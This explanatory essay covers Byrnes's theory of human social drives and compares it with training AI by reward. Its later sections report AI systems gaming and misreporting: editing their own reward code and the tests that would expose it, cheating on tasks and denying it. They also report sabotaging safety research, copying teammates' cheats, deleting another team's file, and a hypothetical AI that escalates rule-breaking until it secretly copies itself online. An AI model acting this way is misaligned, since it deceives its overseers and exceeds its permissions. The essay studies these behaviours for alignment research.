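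This leaves a gap between innate rules and learned ideas. *Asterisk* gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the steering part has no concept of a scientist. To bridge the gap, Byrnes proposes a set of predictors called Thought Assessors, which work much like the salt predictor that Pope described in rats. Each one receives inputs from many neurons in the learning part and learns to predict a single innate reaction, such as crying, using only the inputs that improve its predictions.

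Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine mild signs of danger with overall safety. The predictor for laughter gradually learns which other situations have this combination, until a joke or an awkward silence can trigger laughter. An innate reaction is then attached to ideas that the genome could not have specified.

*Asterisk* reviews some evidence for the theory. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most species-specific rules had evolved there. Other laboratories have found circuits in the hypothalamus that drive lonely mice to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song, so a training signal can depend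 on an internal comparison. These findings make the theory plausible, but none tests whether predictors link human social concepts to innate reactions. *Asterisk* describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

### Faces and voices

This theory requires a baby's brainstem to detect that a person is nearby before the baby knows what a person is. Byrnes proposes rough innate detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that babies in their first hour of life followed a moving drawing of a face further with their eyes than one with the same features scrambled. Johnson and John Morton attributed this to an innate mechanism below the cortex that directs attention to faces, and proposed that a separate system learns what individual faces look like.

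The detector may be very crude. In 2002, Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns don't resemble faces. The evidence on voices is similar. Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker reported in 2007 that babies a few days old sucked harder on a pacifier to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds designed to resemble it. But in a 2010 study, newborns liked rhesus monkey calls as much as speech, and only older babies preferred speech. Babies also hear voices in the womb, so some of this preference may come from learning.

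Experiments on monkeys conflict. Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for at least six months without letting them see a face, and they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects. Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised monkeys without faces, but theirs looked more at hands. Even the studies that most favor innate circuitry show only that infants look at people or listen to them. An infant could do both without finding another person's happiness rewarding.

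### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks the human reward function contains separate drives that make other people's feelings matter to us. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two he considers especially important for AI. Sympathy Reward is positive when you think someone you regard as a friend feels good, and negative when you think they feel bad. Approval Reward depends in the same way on how you think the friend feels about you. Both drives reverse toward enemies, producing pleasure in their suffering and a wish to provoke them.

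Byrnes argues that the desire for approval does much more than make people enjoy compliments. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he describes someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He thinks the saver feels proud from the first day, because they tell their friends about the plan or imagine doing so. Saving is therefore rewarding immediately, although it looks like accepting something unpleasant now for a reward later. Imagined approval is weaker than real approval but available at any time, and Byrnes guesses that many people seek it thousands of times a day. He calls the result pride and thinks it explains why people follow social norms when nobody is watching.

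Byrnes attributes both drives to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but nobody has identified such cells in people. Most of his examples also have another explanation. A baby's parents smile when they feed and comfort it, so smiles could become rewarding because they predict milk and warmth. The salesman who wants customers to like him has learned that being liked leads to money. To support Byrnes, researchers would need to show that approval remains rewarding in people for whom it no longer predicts any other reward.

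### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's main technical claim is about what the social drives take as input. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the learner is thinking:

Behaviorist: r = R(actions, world)

Non-behaviorist: r = R(actions, world, thoughts)

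If you realize that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased, although nothing around you has changed. AI researchers rarely use rewards that depend on the agent's internal state in this way. The main exception is a curiosity reward, which depends on how much an event surprises the agent.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with his story of the distant aliens. On the first day, the supernatural being offers a good deal in which pressing the button will annoy one alien with a speck of dust and prevent 100,000 people from ever getting HIV. Byrnes would press it. Each day the deal gets worse, until the button destroys the aliens' planet in return for a bubble tea. He compares this to an AI in a laboratory that breaks a minor rule, gets away with it and earns more reward. It then tries slightly larger violations and eventually secretly copies itself onto the internet.

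The person stops accepting the deals, but the AI does not. With made-up numbers, the last offer looks like this:

| | Person with a sympathy drive | AI with a behaviorist reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tea | 1 | 1 |
| Reward when thinking about the dead aliens | −50 | 0 |
| Total if nobody finds out | −49 | 1 |

Developers could add a penalty of 50 for destroying planets, but the AI would receive it only if they noticed the destruction. If p is the chance that they notice, the AI's expected reward is 1 − 50p, which is positive whenever p is below 2%. The person's total does not depend on p.

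The sympathy drive also has to keep producing real reward signals, because an aversion to harming others that came only from past punishments would fade once the punishments stopped. With a learning rate of 0.5, an aversion of 50 would fall below 1 after six unpunished harms. Byrnes gives the example of a fear of spiders. If the innate circuit responded only to the sight of a spider, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about. He thinks the fear persists because a predictor detects the belief that a spider is near and triggers the unpleasant signal even when you can't see it. He thinks concern for people who are out of sight persists in the same way.

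In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes emphasized that the brain stops updating its sense of other people when they are absent. He corrected this in 2026, writing that pausing the updates can preserve a phobia as easily as a kindness. The key feature of the alien case, he wrote, is that the reward depends on believing the aliens are happy. But a reward that depends on beliefs can also give people a reason to avoid uncomfortable ones. Byrnes acknowledges that people often ignore someone else's suffering because doing so feels better.

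One reader guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that police and mutual dependence restrain people more than sympathy does. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such motivation is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is.

### What can psychopathy tell us?

People who lack these drives but are otherwise capable would be good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce concern for others. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes writes that he has known a couple of "high-functioning sociopaths" very well. They understood science, language and other people, and could correctly say what was honorable or fair, but honor and fairness didn't motivate them. They had grown up in the same society as everyone else. These are only his impressions of a couple of people, and "sociopath" is not a formal diagnosis.

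Clinical research provides better evidence on psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness, shallow emotions and often impulsive or criminal behavior. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied 7-year-old twins in Britain and estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the most callous children and the average child. This is evidence that callousness is partly innate, but it does not show which part of the brain differs.

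Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched films of hands hurting or caressing each other. Brain areas that respond to a person's own pain and touch were less active in the offenders than in the other men. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank considerably. The offenders seemed largely able to share others' feelings but less inclined to do so unprompted, which is roughly what we would expect if their sympathy drive were weak.

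In some experiments, people with psychopathy are slow to learn which actions lead to punishment, so they may differ in how they learn or pay attention as well as in what they find rewarding. The brain-scan literature also looks more consistent than it is. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues (2021) found that reviews of structural brain scans in psychopathy mentioned a smaller share of negative results than the original studies had reported. There is good evidence that callousness is partly heritable, but only suggestive evidence that a weak social reward causes it.

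Some people are clever and callous, and Byrnes expects AI developers to build systems that are too. He thinks developers will include drives that make a system capable, such as curiosity, and will invent new ones, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. A system doesn't need sympathy to be useful, so they can leave it out. He is less sure about present-day language models, which pick up some approval-seeking behavior by imitating human text.

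### Can developers do better than parents?

Defenders of shard theory reply that choosing the reward gives developers an enormous advantage. Evolution selected human rewards for their effect on reproduction, whereas developers can reward cooperation from the start. Parents have nothing like this power. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares a parent's praise with the inner reward of a child who enjoys defiant thoughts. The last column extends his comparison to AI:

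| | Child's inner reward | Parents' praise | Developers' reward for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns it | The defiant thought itself | Good behavior, or not getting caught | Output that scores well |
| Is it really rewarding? | Always | Sometimes, but the child may dislike it | Yes, the training algorithm applies it directly |
| How often? | Perhaps 3,000 times a day | A few times a day | After every graded attempt |

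Developers do better than parents in the last two rows. In the first row, they have much the same problem as parents, because they usually grade what a system does without knowing why it did it. Byrnes accepts that developers who could read a system's innermost thoughts, and reward exactly the right ones, would eventually get an AI that shared their aims. They might even be able to give it the reward button, since it would want to keep those aims.

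Without that ability, rewarding kindness or honesty directly is harder than it sounds. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying, which seems sensible, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which seems dangerous, because developers can punish only the lies they detect. Pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules has a similar flaw. He expects the robot to want people to notice it following the rules, which is different from taking pride in following them.

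A defender of shard theory objected that rewarding an AI for an undetected falsehood need not teach it to deceive, because the reward strengthens whatever thoughts produced the statement. If the AI was only repeating a phrase that had worked before, it would learn to repeat the phrase, and people would soon notice and stop rewarding it. This account is reasonable for a simple system but less reassuring for one that already predicts what its overseers will check, because the reward could strengthen those predictions too.

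Another reader suggested raising an AI as people raise children, with an "alignment curriculum" of conversation and teaching. Byrnes replied that the training environment matters but cannot make up for a bad enough reward function. He pointed out that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country. But twin studies cover only the ordinary range of families, and developers can vary an AI's experience far more than parents can vary a child's. Byrnes allows for this, saying that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela raised among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

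### Designing social drives for an AI

Byrnes's main complaint is that hardly anyone works on the problem. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximize it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can reverse what a system learns. A game-playing program rewarded for losing instead of winning will become an expert at losing. He wants researchers to find out how the human reward function produces compassion and use it as a starting point for AI.

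In his 2026 notes, he tries to do this for a future AI that learns as the brain does. He would include sympathy and approval, and leave out their reversed versions for enemies. Developers could use existing software to detect human faces and speech, search the AI's network for its concepts of human emotions, and connect the two to the reward. The AI would also watch videos of people and talk with them.

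Byrnes does not think sympathy would be enough. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He thinks the drive for approval prevents this in people by making them proud to respect each other's wishes. An AI would need the right balance between the two drives, and nobody knows what that balance is. The AI could also care about the wrong things. It might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

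Byrnes spent a long time on the worry that people are honest only because they might get caught. A very powerful AI could often be sure that it would not get caught. Byrnes notices that he imagines being caught whenever he is tempted to lie. But he does this even when the other person would not mind the lie, and annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mostly cares about seeing himself as honest. He thinks this kind of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if an AI acquired it in the right way.

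Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. The man might take up wine because people he admires do, or because he loves the taste and comes to admire others who share that love. Byrnes fears that an AI following the first route would learn to appear honest, because appearing honest earns approval. He prefers the second route, in which an AI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He would ask such an AI to advise people on the dangers of more powerful systems. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes his other ideas even less.

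Byrnes next wants to study why human personalities differ. He hopes to learn which innate drives lead some people to tell others unwelcome truths, and how strong those drives are. Twin studies alone are not enough, because they estimate how much genes contribute to a trait but do not identify the rewards those genes affect.

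## Does training a language model resemble a human lifetime?

Byrnes designed social drives for a future AI that learns as the brain does. Today's language models instead get most of their behavior by copying human text, and they are trained on text about reward before they receive any. Some of these differences make forecasts based on human lives too gloomy, and others make them too hopeful.

### Imitation without wanting to imitate

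In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behavior, which brains cannot do. If the next letter in a text is "a", the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context. A brain also learns by predicting, but it predicts sights and sounds, whereas its actions are commands to muscles. For example, a boy may know what his father will shout at the television without ever shouting it himself.

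Byrnes thinks people imitate each other only because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes from reward. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pretraining, by contrast, raises the probability of whatever the writer put next, regardless of whether the writer was kind or cruel.

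Byrnes also writes that a person without social drives who watched a man queue for ice cream would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but would care about this only if they already liked ice cream. By contrast, a model trained on many stories about people who wait their turn will tend to write like someone who waits their turn.

One reader doubted that people imitate only because they want to, and suggested that children absorb a great deal from their culture without choosing to, including the knowledge that hidden objects still exist. Children might absorb kindness the same way, the reader thought. Byrnes replied that baby chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist even when they have never met another animal. He added that kindness cannot be a background assumption, because people everywhere know they could be unkind instead. The reader accepted that brains and language models learn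 in fundamentally different ways, but still thought culture might help form the social drives themselves.

Imitation mostly supports optimistic forecasts about current models. People are rarely kind as the first step of a ruthless scheme, so a model that copies human kindness is probably copying sincere kindness. Byrnes accepts this for the language models of 2025, with the caveats that much of their training text is fiction and that they sometimes generalize in ways people would not.

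### How much ability comes from pretraining?

Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with the example of a model trying to write a difficult mathematical proof. The chances in the table are his guesses. The last column gives each improvement in bits, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old one.

| Training completed so far | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
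|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95% of the total. Byrnes puts the share at 99% elsewhere in the essay and concludes that later training mostly selects among patterns of behavior the model already has.

This measure can mislead about a model's goals. Many of the 156 bits go toward writing sensible mathematical prose, which a kind model and a ruthless one both need to do. The last two stages add only about 8 bits, but that is enough to make a behavior 300 times as common. A trait that appears in one of every 600 pretrained answers could appear in half of the answers after those stages.

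Training on feedback usually includes a brake. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new policy, π, moves away from the pretrained one, π₀. For a fixed reward r, the best policy under this rule gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model answers a question politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the share of polite answers rises to 65%. With β at 0.1, nearly all answers are polite. An answer that the pretrained model would never give stays at zero however large its reward.

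The brake also keeps the model capable. Byrnes notes that without it, a model can learn to print nonsense, such as one word repeated, that happens to get a high score from the reward model. By contrast, an AI that had to learn everything from reward would learn nothing useful unless developers optimized it hard, so a flaw in the reward would do more damage.

### If reward supplies more of the ability

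Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behavior into lasting kindness, strategic kindness that would turn to betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as rudeness and rambling. Suppose the shares are 60%, 3% and 37%. Training on raters' feedback removes the rudeness and rambling, but raters cannot tell the two kinds of kindness apart, so the ratio of lasting to strategic kindness stays at 20 to 1. Byrnes expects this advantage to fade as RL on checkable tasks grows.

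RL on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it. If it favored strategic kindness tenfold, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, and Byrnes's argument depends only on the ratio falling. He bases it partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He accepts that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating and that developers can fix them, but he does not know whether they can eliminate the loss of honesty.

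Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between the two stages, so it is hard to tell how far this shift has gone. Late in 2026, though, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference must come from something the loss does not measure.

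Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Lorica (2026) cites a larger gap between two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, with GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149, and attributes much of it to RL. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

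Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still holds that other methods mostly make use of the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict. So RL's contribution has been large, but it won't necessarily keep growing relative to that of pretraining.

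The only direct figures on how to split computing between pretraining and RL come from small or simplified systems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on a model with 20 million parameters, in which the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the computing budget grew. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. The journalist Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which helps other companies train models, as saying that more than half of its training work involves RL, but this figure doesn't measure computing.

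Greater use of RL has its own risks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more RL.

The more a model learns from reward, the more its training resembles a person's learning over a lifetime. But the model's rewards come from test results instead of company or affection, so its goals may become less like a person's, which would make the analogy less reassuring.

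### Reading about reward before receiving any

Children care about their friends long before they hear of reward circuits. This order was central to Turner's and Byrnes's explanation of why most people do not wirehead. In 2022, Turner applied similar reasoning to AI. He thought the pursuit of reward could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in RL, when the system would not yet know what reward was. Training would therefore have no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

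In December 2025, Turner withdrew this argument. It still seems right to him for people, and it would fit an agent that starts from random weights, like the Pac-Man player. But a language model's pretraining data includes text about RL and about AI systems that exploit their rewards, so the model can reason about reward on its first graded task. Turner explained that in 2022 he had mostly pictured a robot whose trainer presses a reward button, and that he had not deeply understood language models. He had acknowledged at the time that he had not analyzed the effects of applying RL to a pretrained model.

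A calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model thinks about what the grader will check in about one attempt in 1,000, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of this kind of thinking by the ratio of the success rates, 1.2. After 38 rounds, the model would think about the grader in about half of its attempts. If it had never had such thoughts, the odds would stay at zero however many rounds it trained.

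Knowing about reward makes it possible for a model to optimize for reward, but doesn't make it likely. If thinking about the grader did not improve the model's results, the ratio would be 1 and nothing would change. A model could also think about the grader only as a means of finishing the task. Under Byrnes's "finders keepers" principle, if a model already solved its tasks reliably, there would be no prediction error to strengthen a new way of thinking.

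Developers weaken that last protection when they keep making the tasks harder. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained a coding model that began to solve most of its problems partway through RL. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder problems throughout the run. A person who has settled into a comfortable life makes fewer prediction errors, but the model's new failures keep producing them, so a way of thinking that appears late in training can still earn credit.

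Turner also worries about a risk that doesn't depend on which thoughts earn reward. Models are trained on many descriptions of AI, including the stereotype that smart AI systems always chase reward, and a model that regards itself as a smart AI might act out that role. Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. Developers could address it by changing the training text about AI instead of the model's tasks.

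Turner would separate the two causes by checking whether the behavior also appears in a model that has never read about AI. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously. The comparison with humans understates this risk, because people's resistance to wireheading depends partly on their early ignorance of reward, and a language model never has that ignorance.

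### One life or many training runs

A person and a language model also learn under very different conditions.

| | Human lifetime | Typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| When learning stops | At death | At release, apart from what fits in the context window |
| Form of experience | One continuous life | Many separate tasks |
| Copies | One | Many at once |
| Source of reward | Circuits in the brain | Graders outside the model |
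| Second chances | None | Developers can retrain |

Freezing a model's weights at release prevents later experience from changing its goals. One dose changed the hypothetical dog owner's preferences, but a released model that encountered something equally tempting would not change, because its weights would not be updated. Freezing the weights also prevents the model from learning from its mistakes. Byrnes points out that a learner that never stops learning gets feedback on whatever it has just done, so each new situation is new only once. A frozen model can repeat an error in every conversation until its developers retrain it.

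Byrnes expects future AI to revise its weights as it works, so an AI that has good intentions when tested might not keep them. Continuous learning would also make supervision harder. Suppose such an AI has spent six months planning a new company, and a weaker, more trustworthy AI checks one in every thousand of its decisions. Each decision relies on six months of learning that the checker lacks, so Byrnes thinks checking a few of them would be hardly easier than redoing the whole project. Some developers have already begun to combine training with use. Cursor, for example, releases versions of its model to users and applies RL to their real interactions with it.

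Training a model on separate tasks removes many of the consequences that people learn from. Someone who cheats a neighbor still has to live next door, but a model that misleads a simulated customer in training usually never deals with that customer again, so it gets no practice at keeping someone's trust for years. Separate tasks also give the model less reason to develop ambitions beyond the task, which is reassuring. Both effects may weaken as tasks get longer.

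Longer tasks also make credit assignment harder. According to Cursor, a single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with one reward at the end. If the model calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the right choice more probable, and the algorithm trains the model to make that choice without the hint. A person or program must first notice the mistake, but the correction is then more precise than any a parent could make to a single decision in a child's day.

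The number of attempts shifts the forecast in the other direction. Small chances add up over many attempts, as they did for the person who might try a drug on a whim, and a model makes far more attempts than a person does. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of finding a way to cheat its grader, the chance that it finds one within 5 million attempts is over 99%. All the attempts train the same weights, so one discovery can affect every copy. A callous person usually lives among kinder people who can restrain them, but identical copies of a model provide no such check on each other.

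A person's reward circuits are inside the brain and keep working throughout life, but a model's graders are outside it, and a model with frozen weights receives no reward once training ends. If it had come to want reward itself, it could get more only by influencing some future training. If it had learned to please graders, it might treat users as graders, or behave worse when it could tell that nobody was checking. People can also behave worse when nobody is checking, though their innate social drives seem to reward some kinds of behavior even in private.

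Developers' main advantage over parents is that they can start again. Parents who learn that their child has become a skilled liar can't return to the week before the lying started, but a developer who finds a model exploiting a flaw in a task can fix the task and train again. Cursor created some of its tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to rebuild it. The model once recovered part of the deleted code by working out the format of a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring.

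The benefit of retraining depends on what the tests can detect. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with a serious flaw, and developers discard every model that fails their tests. If the tests catch 90% of flawed models and never reject a good one, about 1% of the models that pass will be flawed. If the flaw includes behaving well during tests, so that the tests catch only 10% of flawed models, about 9% of those that pass will be flawed, compared with 10% without testing. Retraining therefore protects well against clumsy cheating but much less well against deception.

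### Can human text replace social drives?

Most people who use language models find them fairly considerate, although the comparison with the brain, on its own, suggests that a model should resemble a clever person without sympathy, since nobody wrote a sympathy drive into its reward. A common explanation is that pretraining makes models more like people than their rewards would. People with social drives wrote the training text, and a model that imitates it also picks up habits that those drives produced, such as apologizing or caring what others think.

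Byrnes grants this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He notes that many people see it as grounds for hope, while pessimists reply that the humanlike behavior is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. He does not take a side ("Beats me," he writes) because he does not expect language models to develop into human-level AI.

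Imitation may not fully replace a drive, because a person's sympathy drive keeps producing reward signals, while a model's imitation of sympathy comes from text it was trained on before RL began. If RL then repeatedly rewards inconsiderate shortcuts, the imitation produces no reward signal to counteract this, although developers can add one by continuing to train on feedback.

But habits do not wear away unless something acts against them. Many RL tasks, such as proving a theorem, give a model no opportunity to be unkind, and a model whose weights are frozen at release would keep whatever kindness it had. Pretraining also teaches a model what people ordinarily intend, which a hand-written reward does not. Byrnes accepts that a current model asked to help make paperclips will help in a normal human way, but he expects an AI whose desires came from a few lines of reward code to follow the code,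 even if its programmers meant something else. So for current models, human text deserves more weight than the brain comparison gives it, at least until RL does much more to shape how they treat people.

### Where the analogy is closest

The analogy is closest for a kind of AI that developers have not yet built. Byrnes expects it to learn its goals from a reward function, plan using a learned value function and keep learning as it works, without directly imitating human text. He thinks its safety problems will be more like those of MuZero than those of language models. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by planning with its own model of the game. Byrnes says others, including the AI researchers David Silver, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, also expect powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning agents or something similar.

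Coding agents that go through heavy RL on long tasks are an intermediate case, especially if their developers keep training them on real use. The analogy is weakest for a chatbot that has had only pretraining and light training on feedback, since reward did little more than strengthen or weaken habits it had copied from people.

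## Do AI systems trained by reward come to seek it?

If AI training resembles a human lifetime, a system trained by reward should come to seek the things that regularly accompany reward, and should only rarely seek reward itself. Small game-playing agents fit this description well. Language models are harder to judge because they have a concept of a grader, and some adjust their behavior to suit the grader.

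### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The agents were rewarded only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

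An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found agents that headed for the usual corner instead of the cheese, in mazes like those Turner and Udell later studied. Other agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so they had learned to follow color more than shape. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, although half were useless.

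Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

Even a single agent could learn two different goals. The CoinRun agents had a critic, which estimated value, and an actor, which chose moves. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers let agents pass through that wall, the actor ran through it in all 114 tests. Byrnes expects a person's value function to guide their plans, but these agents' learned behavior did not match their learned value function.

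None of these agents was seeking reward, since they missed it by ignoring the coin. Their goals were things that had accompanied reward in training, as the lifetime analogy predicts. But Langosco and colleagues explain the same behavior with the evolution analogy, so the results don't support one analogy over the other. The results suggest that designers can influence which goal an agent learns if they know which situations to include in training. Because the agents learned only from screen pixels, the results are weak evidence about systems that already have a concept of reward.

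### Language models that rewrote their reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether rewarding a language model for minor dishonesty would lead to more serious misbehavior. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could exploit. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The final task, which was not part of the training, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

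The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In 7 of these, it also changed the tests that could have exposed the edit. A model without the special training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner cites the study as showing 8 edits in 33,000 trials, close to the 7 concealed edits but well below the total of 45. He takes the result as evidence that models do not care about tampering with reward.

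The low rate supports him, especially since the training had encouraged dishonesty. But the training also raised the rate from zero, although nobody had rewarded the model for editing its reward code. The trials also measured only what the model did before tampering had earned it any reward. This is like measuring how often people try a drug for the first time, which doesn't show how they behave afterward.

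In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then applied RL on real training tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the tests recorded as a success. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

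When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere, much as people who bluff in poker do not usually become liars at home. The reward was the same with or without that prompt, so the difference must have come from how the model understood what it was doing. This is some of the best evidence for Turner's view that reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action as well as the action itself.

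*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports similar generalisation after training on examples instead of rewards. After learning to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, a model cheated successfully on 78% of tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28%. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, so the cheating did not have to generalise far.

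### How often do current models cheat?

Models also cheat without any such experiment. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes models that changed tests or scoring code to get higher scores. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in a British government test, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the test, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat, and its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

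The security company Gray Swan found very large differences in how often models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds the highest rate and notes that the seven lowest all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
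|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Training on rewards evidently does not always lead to frequent cheating. The range fits the lifetime analogy, in which the details of training shape what a system learns to do. However, we cannot tell from the figures why a model cheats. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent could have been careless about other people's work and had no interest in a score.

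Some cheating seems to be imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' earlier work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", and most copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Acceptance therefore mattered, but an agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy a method that had just failed. People also pick up bad habits from colleagues, but training on text gives a language model a direct tendency to continue whatever pattern is in front of it.

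### Whose preferences does a model follow?

A model that wants to please its grader will behave just like one that wants to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a method with three steps:

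1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which said that the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these.
2. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
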